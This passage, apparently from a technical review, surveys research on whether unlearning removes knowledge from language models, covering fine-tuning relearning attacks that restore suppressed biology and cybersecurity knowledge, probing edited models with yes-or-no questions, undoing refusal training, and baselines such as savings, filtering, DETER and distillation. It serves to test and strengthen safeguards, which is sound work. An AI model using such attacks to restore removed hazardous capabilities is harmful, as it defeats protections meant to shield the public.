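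A model can answer a question about V correctly by guessing, by inferring the answer from T, or by using facts still in its weights. To check that T doesn't reveal the answers to V, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So if an unlearned model scores far above 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, the facts in V were still in its weights.

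Fine-tuning on T can bring back V because unlearning often blocks many facts through one mechanism. For example, LUNAR adds the same vector to the activations for every forgotten fact. A model that learns to cancel this vector on T will probably cancel it on V too.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains on wrong answers. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They made the unlearning as strong as they could without lowering accuracy on retained material by more than 5%. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on V after fine-tuning was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

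This ratio makes recovery look a little more complete than it was, because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score. The need to protect retained material doesn't explain the failure to remove the knowledge either. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, fine-tuning on T brought back most of the forgotten dates.

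The results were different for the birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the ratio was below 35%, roughly what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly every birthday. RMU still failed to remove them. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and tests on invented facts may overstate how well an unlearning method works.

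Deeb and Roger tested whether the attack detects knowledge that is certainly present by deliberately hiding some in a model. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

Recovering the facts in V is strong evidence that they survived, but failing to recover them is weaker evidence that they are gone. If a model blocked each fact by a separate mechanism, undoing the blocks on T would leave those on V in place. The test also doesn't work for skills such as writing Perl, because T and V would overlap: any set of Perl programs teaches some of the Perl that other programs need.

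### High-variance directions return first

Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mostly moves activations along high-variance directions, used the same attack to measure how far relearning reverses that movement. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, hᵤ the same activation after unlearning, and hᵣ the activation after relearning. Recovery along the k-th principal direction vₖ is then

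Rₖ = (hᵤ − hᵣ) · vₖ / (hᵤ − h₀) · vₖ.

Recovery is 100% if the activation has moved all the way back and 0% if it hasn't moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery was often above 90% along the directions with the highest variance and much lower along the others.

The researchers derive this pattern from a linear approximation of training. Each step of fine-tuning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap along vₖ, and this fraction is proportional to the variance σₖ². The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, and after t steps

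Rₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²t),

where c is a constant. Suppose cσₖ²t has reached 3 for some direction, so that recovery is 95%. A direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3%, and would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

Xiao and colleagues argue that training for longer on T need not restore V, because gradients along low-variance directions differ from one text to the next and largely cancel out. The formula alone implies that an attacker who trains for long enough recovers everything. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set, which is likely if both come from the same field.

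Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the mean direction and the top few principal directions from every activation before computing the forget loss, so the loss acts mostly on the low-variance directions. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, applies a similar idea to the weight update. It removes the mean and the most common directions from the activations (24 directions) and the gradients (36) before multiplying them. The resulting update should be specific to the unwanted fact.

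The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on V before and after fine-tuning on T. MLP Breaking is the loss that turns the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
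| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row shows the best result so far on this kind of test. After relearning, the biology score was within two points of guessing, and the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 65.1% to 64.5%. With plain RMU, the MMLU score fell to 45.5% in the biology experiment, and most of the hazardous knowledge still returned.

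MCU accounts for only part of the drop in the relearned score. Without CIR, MCU lowered the score by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score by 18.6 points on cybersecurity and 29.1 on biology. CIR also steers training away from common directions, so this fits the theory about variance, but the theory doesn't explain why CIR helped MLP Breaking so much more than RMU.

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory more directly by changing which directions they excluded from the loss while keeping the number the same. With CIR and MLP Breaking in place, the relearned cybersecurity score was 31.6% when they excluded the top 32 directions, 36.9% when they excluded the next 32, and 37.6% when they excluded 32 random ones. On biology, with eight directions, the scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. Excluding the high-variance directions helped more, but only by a few points.

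They emphasise the gap between the unlearned and relearned scores, which makes the advantage of the top directions look larger. On cybersecurity, this gap was 5.7 points for the top directions and 17.7 for random ones. But over a third of that difference arose because the model with random directions started at 19.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Rising to 25% requires no knowledge, so the final score is the better measure.

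The method also seems sensitive to details. When the researchers stopped treating the mean as a separate direction, the relearned biology score rose from 26.4% to 35.4%, a worse result than with CIR alone. But the gains carried over to Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models of similar size.

### Is only damaging unlearning reversible?

Sondej and Yang explain the ease of relearning differently. Ordinary unlearning damages general representations that harmful and harmless facts share, as when unlearning the capital of France also weakens the model's knowledge of the capital of Spain. Fine-tuning on the attacker's text repairs these representations because the text uses them too, and the hazardous facts that depended on them return. This would also explain why harmless biology text was enough to undo RMU.

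To test this, they ran 50 unlearning runs on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and applied the same fine-tuning attack to each. They counted a model as damaged once its loss on retained text rose more than 0.1% above the starting value. The attack never restored accuracy above its level at that moment, so it reversed only the forgetting that happened after the damage began.

If this pattern held in general, a developer could predict, without running any attack, whether unlearning would last. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in their runs. The pattern is therefore partly a fit to their data and needs testing on other models and methods.

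In the paper's main comparison, CIR ran until the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and the model was then fine-tuned for 100 epochs on other facts from the same field. The paper reports that, after this fine-tuning, the drop in accuracy from CIR was over 30 times as large as the drop from the best earlier method on cybersecurity, and 80 times as large on biology. The ratios are this large mainly because the earlier methods lowered accuracy so little. Those methods were allowed to raise the Wikipedia loss by 3%, because at 0.1% none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point even before the fine-tuning.

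The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that low damage is not enough to prevent relearning. MLP Breaking with CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only about 0.1%, yet the model's cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.2%, 12 points above guessing. The study with 50 runs measured damage on retained text about computing and technology instead, so these results don't clearly refute its findings.

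Some of those 12 points may not reflect recovered hazardous knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Fine-tuning on T could have taught the model to prefer long, detailed answers. A test with options more closely matched in length and detail would show how much of the gain comes from recovered knowledge.

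CIR also relies on the unwanted knowledge being rare. A fact about one virus has its own representations, which remain after CIR removes the common ones, but a tendency such as deceptiveness may be common across texts. Sondej and Yang expect that removing such a tendency would require a different way of choosing directions. Their experiments covered a few hundred short facts, far fewer than a developer would have to remove to make a model safe.

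### Eight examples of Perl

Results for skills are worse. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a November 2026 study from the AI company Reflection, Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl. They tested the model by running the programs it wrote. An edit counted as selective only if the share of working programs fell by less than 10 percentage points in both Python and Bash, and the loss on general text rose by less than 0.05 nats per token. None of the methods they tried was both selective and durable.

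When RMU was applied to every layer, training was hard to stop in time. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly and then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In five more runs, the researchers tried to stop training automatically once the model had lost enough of its Perl ability, but in three of them the damage to Bash passed the limit first. Five later runs that included Bash in the retain set all failed in the same way.

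RMU on a single layer did less damage. In all five runs, it removed at least half of the model's Perl performance while staying within the damage limits, although the researchers chose the stopping points afterwards from saved copies. They then fine-tuned these five models on eight examples, and each model regained at least half of the Perl performance it had lost.

When the capability is a skill, the training examples inevitably teach some of what the test measures, so the argument has to rest on how few examples are needed. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language from nothing, but they might be enough for a model that still knows Python and general programming to pick up some Perl syntax. A comparison with a model that had never learned Perl would show whether the examples restored old knowledge or taught new syntax, but the study doesn't include one.

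These results don't contradict those for CIR, because the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Sondej and Yang | Proud and Fram |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Short facts about biology and cybersecurity | Perl programming |
| Main method | CIR | RMU, with some runs of other methods but not CIR |
| Damage allowed | 0.1% higher loss on general text | 0.05 nats higher loss, and 10 points in Python and Bash |
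| Relearning data | Other facts from the same field | Perl examples |
| Score | Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of programs that work |

For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, an increase of 0.05 is 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% allowed for CIR. The single-layer Perl edits may well have done more than 0.1% damage, in which case Sondej and Yang would have predicted that fine-tuning could reverse them. Testing CIR on Perl would be more informative, but Perl may be a hard case because it shares loops, variables and functions with other languages. Removing the common directions might leave little to unlearn beyond Perl's syntax.

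Proud and Fram also confirmed that a little fine-tuning is enough to undo a model's training to refuse requests, even when that training was designed to resist the deletion of directions.

### Answers the model recognises but doesn't produce

A relearning test can also be misleading if its baseline score is too low. For example, if a score of 30% after unlearning understates the model's remaining capability, a later rise to 60% exaggerates how much fine-tuning restored.

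Proud and Fram found that how often they could recover a suppressed fact depended heavily on how they asked for it. They used RMU to suppress geography facts in two Qwen3 models, then tested each fact by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the right answer and several wrong ones. After the deepest edits, at layer 27, the right answer ranked first only 47–60% of the time. They then asked about each candidate answer separately, with questions such as "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?", and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes". This method identified the right answer for every fact in all eight runs.

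Earlier, Sondej and Yang found that losses on intermediate activations, such as the one RMU uses, stopped a model from both recognising and producing answers. The depth of the edit might explain the difference. Layer 27 is three-quarters of the way through these models, so earlier layers may already have retrieved the fact. Sondej and Yang got their best results in layers 6 to 12 of 32. But all the RMU edits in the geography experiment exceeded the researchers' limits on damage to other abilities, so they are poor examples of successful unlearning.

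In a second geography experiment, Qwen3-8B had learned to refuse the target questions and, if an attacker removed the refusal, to give a plausible wrong answer. It refused all 159 test questions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then generated candidate answers. When these included the right answer, asking the edited Qwen3-8B yes-or-no questions identified it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

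Over all 159 questions, the procedure was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the small model's own most frequent answer, so an attacker would have gained nothing from it. The experiment shows that the knowledge survived, but an attacker could get facts this well known more easily elsewhere.

### Recovery that disappears when saved

The numerical precision of the weights can also change the result of a relearning test. Training usually keeps weights at 32-bit precision, but developers often release and run models in a 16-bit format called bf16. Rounding the weights to bf16 can undo relearning by erasing small changes to them, just as quantisation can undo unlearning. Near a weight of 0.0123, for example, rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00003.

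Proud and Fram fine-tuned one of their Perl-unlearned models on between 8 and 512 examples at different learning rates. In the gentlest attack, which used eight examples and a learning rate of one millionth, 82% of the recovered performance was missing when they tested the model in 16-bit form. At ten times that learning rate or more, almost all of the recovered performance remained in the cases where there was enough to measure.

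Rounding the weights when a model is saved does not prevent an attacker from recovering the capability, since the attacker can use a higher learning rate. But a tester who fine-tunes only at a low learning rate and scores the saved model could conclude that unlearning was durable when rounding had erased the small weight changes that restored the capability.

### Delay or removal?

LOCUS, which projects directions out of selected weight matrices and then trains, slows relearning. Das and Roy fine-tuned unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B on 100 WMDP biology samples held out from unlearning, and measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions as fine-tuning went on. The original model scored 64.8%.

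| Method | Unlearned | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Loss on activations | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After 100 steps, the model had regained 20.6 of the 27 points it had lost, or 76%, and was still improving by about 7 points every 50 steps, though Das and Roy call the capability "substantially suppressed" at that point. Smaller Gemma and Phi models regained about 74% each. After LOCUS, fine-tuning took 100 steps to reach the score it reached in 25 after gradient difference, so LOCUS made the attack about four times as long. Someone who can run 25 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run 100. Das and Roy conclude that their method delays recovery but does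 not prevent it.

The 100 samples came from the same benchmark as the test, and Das and Roy don't report checking whether one question reveals the answer to another. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores.

An attack of fixed size can't establish how robust an unlearning method is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same mild attack, which trains on 50 documents for at most 500 steps. The paper notes that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so its scores can only rank the methods.

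Some recent methods have resisted attacks of this size. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a training scheme to NPO that is meant to make later fine-tuning less effective. After relearning from 60 forget-set samples, Zephyr-7B scored 63% on WMDP biology with plain NPO, close to its original score, and 36% with the added scheme. The lower score is still 11 points above guessing, and an attacker could collect more than 60 samples.

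*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each entry separately. The paper measures how long a prefix of an answer the model needs to produce the rest. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, a model unlearned using NPO with this optimiser stayed close to one trained only on the retained data. A model unlearned using RMU with an ordinary optimiser recovered much more sharply. Repeating the experiment would be worthwhile on facts from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger found harder to remove.

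### Relearning after deletion

Almost all of this evidence concerns gradient-based unlearning. LOCUS includes a projection, but the projection's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the training that follows. The projection also acts on the input side of each weight matrix, so the information stays in the incoming activation, as it does when WP replaces W in the toy example. Fine-tuning only has to change the matrix so that its output depends on that information again.

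Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested a cruder form of deletion on small language models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT (66 million parameters), this lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it back to 0.915.

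The concept partly returned, some of it in neurons in earlier layers. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words before. So a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere after the neurons that carry it are deleted.

This experiment shows how quickly a damaged network can relearn a concept, but not that the concept survived the deletion. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the same labelled sentences that had first taught it the task, so the data contained everything the model needed to relearn the concept. It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered. In DistilGPT2, removing the same number of random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, and the model recovered from that too, though more slowly.

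Proud and Fram tried a more precise form of deletion on Gemma 2 2B. They used PISCES, which edits the weights linked to features found by a sparse autoencoder, to remove knowledge about Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland. Fine-tuning restored most of the models that had lost the same knowledge through RMU, but it didn't restore the PISCES models to the same threshold. Several models also resisted recovery after edits to randomly chosen features, so the editing may simply have made the models harder to restore, whether or not it hit the right features. Without that complication, the PISCES result would be the best evidence for deletion in a language model. The edited models could still learn invented facts about as well as the original, so they hadn't lost the ability to learn altogether.

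### Erasure in a network small enough to read

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks so small that researchers can see in the weights what happened to an erased concept. Each network has two layers and learns a rule such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs, called a clause, serves as a concept. After training, some neurons have visibly large weights on the inputs of a particular clause.

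The researchers erased one clause in three ways. They used gradient ascent to train the network to get the clause wrong. For the task-vector method, they trained a copy to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then fine-tuned each network on different data for up to 60 epochs and recorded how many epochs it took to again detect at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median number of epochs for the runs that reached 80%.

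| Erasure method | Erased clause only | Other clauses only | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method barely changed the direction of the weights for the erased clause. Their cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. This small change stopped the network from detecting the clause, and another small change during fine-tuning restored detection, even when the fine-tuning data didn't include the clause. After distillation, the cosine distance was about 1, because the new network had never learned the clause and had arranged its weights differently.

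Kodama and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning on other clauses reversed the erasure or just perturbed the weights at random until the erased clause reappeared. For each neuron, they compared the weight change during fine-tuning with the change during erasure. On average, over 90% of the length of the fine-tuning change lay along the line of the erasure change. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning moved the weights back toward their original values.

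This evidence is weaker than it seems. The inputs in a clause all play the same role, so any kind of training tends to change their weights by similar amounts. Two such changes lie along the same line whether or not one reverses the other. The measure of recovery also counts only correct detections, so a network that answered yes more often to every input would appear to have recovered. The small size of the original change is more convincing, and it fits what fine-tuning attacks on language models suggest.

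None of the three methods deletes a direction. Projecting one out could remove the clause's weights entirely, leaving less for fine-tuning on other clauses to restore. This would be easy to test in a network this simple.

### Relearning after rotation

The closest evidence on rotation comes from losses that push activations at least 90 degrees from their original directions. One of these, MLP Breaking, gave almost no protection without CIR. Circuit Breakers, the best earlier method in Sondej and Yang's tests, also lost nearly all its effect under attack.

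MLP Breaking did far better with CIR, and also outperformed RMU with CIR. Turning activations away from their original directions can therefore be part of a durable method, but the angle alone isn't enough. Durability seems to depend more on which weights training changes to produce that angle.

These losses let each activation turn differently, so they don't test rotation in the strict sense, which applies one orthogonal matrix to all activations. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. built removal methods around such matrices but didn't report relearning tests.

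The algebra gives some reason to expect quick recovery. Suppose a developer replaces a weight matrix W with QW, where Q rotates a single plane. The correction that restores the original is

W − QW = (I − Q)W,

which has rank at most 2, because Q changes nothing outside that plane. The attack on LOCUS used LoRA corrections of rank 8, which could represent this repair exactly. The same rotation also affects every fact that uses the plane, so an attacker who repaired it by training on some facts should recover the others too.

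Deleting a direction should resist fine-tuning better than rotating it when the attacker has few examples, even though undoing a deletion takes a simpler correction. If P deletes the direction v, the correction is W − PW = vvᵀW, which has rank 1. But PW has lost the row vᵀW, so fine-tuning would have to learn it again from data, while the rotated matrix QW still contains everything needed to reconstruct W. How much better deletion works depends on how easily the model can rebuild the lost row from information elsewhere in its weights. Only an experiment that applies both edits to the same direction of the same model could measure the difference.

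## Is a removed capability easier to learn than one never learned?

A model that relearns a skill quickly may have kept part of it, or it may just learn new skills quickly. Qwen3-8B's recovery of Perl from eight examples fits either explanation, because Proud and Fram didn't compare the unlearned model with an equally capable one that had never seen Perl.

*Savings* compares how much data the two models need to reach the same score:

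savings = (data the edited model needs) / (data the never-trained model needs).

If savings is 1, the edited model needs as much data to learn the skill as a model that never had it. If savings is 0.1, it needs a tenth as much, so something useful for the skill has probably survived. At 0, the skill returns without any relevant data, and above 1, the edited model is harder to teach than one that never had the skill.

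### Withholding one skill from a model

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal measured both amounts for models of chess, molecules and web text. They withheld a skill by leaving certain tokens out of the training loss but keeping them in the text, so the never-trained model received these tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them. In chess, the skill was replying to check, which comes up in about 7% of positions. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, they withheld the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. In web text, one of the withheld skills was choosing between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are".

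They compared models with the same *background loss*, which is the prediction error on held-out text that doesn't involve the withheld skill. This controls for how much each model has learned about everything else.

They then took chess models that had learned to reply to check and removed the skill in four ways. The first two were further ordinary training without the in-check examples, for 8 million or 64 million tokens. The third was gradient ascent on those examples, and the fourth was a method like RMU. They then put the in-check examples back into the loss and measured how many tokens of training each model needed to put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check.

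Some removed models started this last stage with a higher score than the never-trained ones, which would make them look like faster learners. To correct for this, Marosi and Antal counted a never-trained model's tokens only after it reached the removed model's starting score. Never-trained models still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, so savings was between 0.05 and 0.2. For ring closure in molecules, they needed 4 to 11 times as many.

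Gradient ascent left the skill especially easy to recover. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary chess training on these models without any in-check examples. They measured the probability on legal moves as a share of the total on legal moves and moves that leave the king in check. This share rose to 0.81–0.91 within 12 steps, but changed by less than 0.03 in never-trained models. Savings is effectively zero here, because practice on other positions was enough to undo the removal.

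A removed capability can be quick to relearn even when the removal withstands unrelated training. After the RMU-like method and 240 more training steps without ring-closure examples, the molecular models still gave the correct ring-closing digit a probability of only 0.01–0.09. Once those examples returned, these models needed only about a seventh to a quarter as many tokens to relearn ring closure as never-trained models needed to learn it.

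### An ambiguous result in web text

For verb agreement, by contrast, never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as models whose skill had been removed, so savings was between about 0.4 and 1.25. At the upper end, the model that had lost the skill had no head start.

This doesn't show that removal worked better in web text, because removal never fully eliminated the skill. A model with no knowledge of agreement would give the right verb form about half the probability. After removal, the models still gave it 61–74%, so Marosi and Antal had to start counting tokens for a never-trained model after it had learned part of the skill. They were then comparing two partly trained models, which makes a ratio near 1 less surprising.

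The range also comes from only seven comparisons and leaves out five unlearned models that were already at the 85% target when the agreement examples were reintroduced. The version of gradient ascent that worked in chess never brought the score below 87%, because it lowered the probabilities of "is" and "are" together and barely changed the model's choice between them. The researchers had to penalise the choice itself to get a lower score.

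### What never-trained models already know

Models never trained on a skill also learned it quickly once examples were added. The most advanced chess models needed at most 0.1–0.8% of the in-check training that a blank network of the same size needed. A molecular model that had never trained on ring closures gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 two training steps after the examples were added. A sudden jump in a score is therefore poor evidence that a capability survived removal if the training data contain examples of it.

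To test whether these models were just good at learning any new rule, Marosi and Antal taught them a control rule. They relabelled the moves with a fixed permutation, so the correct reply to check became an unrelated move. The permuted rule was as predictable as the real one, and blank networks needed nearly the same amount of data to learn either. But never-trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the permuted rule as for the real one, so their advantage came largely from chess knowledge that applied to the real rule.

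Much of that knowledge was about which reply to choose. Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without checks. When these models saw their first check, they ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. They mainly had to learn that they must respond to the check.

Restoring a removed skill with a small weight change isn't good evidence that the skill survived removal. Chess models that had never been trained to reply to check could also learn to do so through rank-16 LoRA corrections, though they needed 1.3 to 3.1 times as many tokens as when all the weights could change.

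The baseline also changes as models improve. Marosi and Antal excluded the names of capital cities from the loss of two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored them at different points in training. The table shows how much data each model then needed to learn the names, as a percentage of what a model trained on them from the start had needed.

| Training steps before the capitals returned | First model | Second model |
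|---|---|---|
| 5,793 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 8,192 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The amount of data needed fell by a factor of 8 in one model and 20 in the other between the first and last rows, although neither had trained on capitals in between. Comparing how many steps models of different ability need to relearn a skill therefore requires a separate baseline for each model.

### A rough baseline for programming languages

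The closest thing to a baseline for the Perl experiment is a 7-billion-parameter model that Marosi and Antal trained after filtering out 97% of the text about Rust, another programming language. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training the filtered model on ordinary web text, about 0.2% of which was Rust. Half of the gap closed after 9.4 million tokens, including roughly 21,000 tokens of Rust.

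The filtered model took much longer to learn to write programs. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, and 17% did after 63 million tokens of web text, which contained about 140,000 tokens of Rust. The figure reached 37% after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. If Perl were similar, eight examples would be far too few to teach it, and most of the recovery in Qwen3-8B would have come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

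But this model had trained on only about 4 billion tokens, and Qwen3-8B on far more. The results for capitals suggest that such a difference could matter a lot. The Perl examples were also not mixed with other text, while the Rust was scattered through it.

### Filtering the training data

Leaving a subject out of the training data produces a model closer to one that never learned it, although filters always miss some text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They compared three kinds of filter. One discarded whole medical documents. Another kept the text but left medical tokens out of the loss, much as Marosi and Antal did with chess. The strictest replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which removed it from the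 model's input as well.

The strictest filter left the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it with RMU. The table shows their results for the largest models as savings.

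| Never-trained baseline | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents discarded | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Medical tokens left out of the loss | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Medical tokens replaced | 13 times | 0.08 |

The choice of baseline changes the answer almost ninefold. Discarding documents can understate the RMU model's head start, because the baseline model still gets some medical training from passages in other documents. In the chess experiments, models that kept even 3% of the in-check examples later needed only a quarter as much training as models that kept none. Replacing medical tokens probably overstates the head start, because fine-tuning also has to teach the model to read words it has never seen. The middle row seems the fairest comparison, and it gives the RMU model a threefold head start.

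EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues for filtering because even a model that never refuses is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about. Its filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of the pretraining text, whereas they continued training the Rust-filtered model on 13% as many tokens as it had already seen. A longer attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models might have succeeded.

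Filtering can also leave much of a capability in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data before training. This lowered the model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

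Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more extreme case. Moonshot built this open model by training the earlier Kimi K3 further, but cut hacking material from the training. Constantin reports Moonshot's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw presumably comes from ordinary programming, which Moonshot had no reason to remove. And since K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, the released model isn't an example of a model that never learned hacking.

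### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Training can make a subject harder for a model to learn than it would be for a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also tried to keep models from learning medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made those documents less probable.

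The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For the RMU column, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
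| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

With the filtered model as the baseline, the largest DETER model has a savings ratio of about 20. This could be partly because gradient ascent counteracted medical text that the filter missed. But filtering individual medical tokens, which should also catch more of that text, raised the requirement to only 0.23 million tokens. Gradient ascent during pretraining therefore seems to make medicine harder to learn later, in addition to preventing the model from learning it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi leave open why.

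As the RMU column shows, RMU made the filtered models about 1.4 times as hard to teach, although they had little medical knowledge for it to hide. Fine-tuning has to undo RMU's disruption before an unlearned model can use whatever it still knows, so the model's savings ratio can understate how much knowledge survived.

How badly a model does before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how hard it will be to teach. Optimisers normally keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for pretraining and gradient ascent. When they used the same averages for both in a 113-million-parameter model, medical loss rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5, and biology loss rose by 25.6 instead of 0.6. But nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions needed about 1.6 times as much medical text as the filtered model.

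DETER makes an attacker train on more text, but not enough to prevent an attack. Even for the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining text. The advantage also shrinks on medical questions, where DETER and token filtering gave similar results by the end of a longer attack. Almost anyone might therefore still be able to retrain a model with a savings ratio of 20.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

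Filtering has to happen before training. After training, a developer can instead remove the capability by unlearning and then distill the model, which means training a new network, the *student*, to imitate it. Distillation made erased clauses much harder to relearn in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the new network matters. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone as the never-trained baseline for Korean. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student began as the bilingual model, and the other began with random weights.

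Both students learned to match the baseline's outputs almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the baseline, while the fresh student learned at about the baseline's speed. The results were similar for multiplication and division. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ in how quickly they learn a skill, depending on whether they once had it.

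This experiment needed a model to copy that had never learned the capability, which a developer wouldn't normally have. In a more practical version, Lee and colleagues used standard methods to remove Korean or arithmetic from a model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation worked less well for arithmetic after RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on the problems to be forgotten and only 62% on the ones to keep.

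The reason distillation should work is that information can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. Let Y be a forgotten fact, θ the teacher's weights, O its outputs on the distillation text, and S the student's weights. The student never sees θ, so if the distillation text itself doesn't reveal Y,

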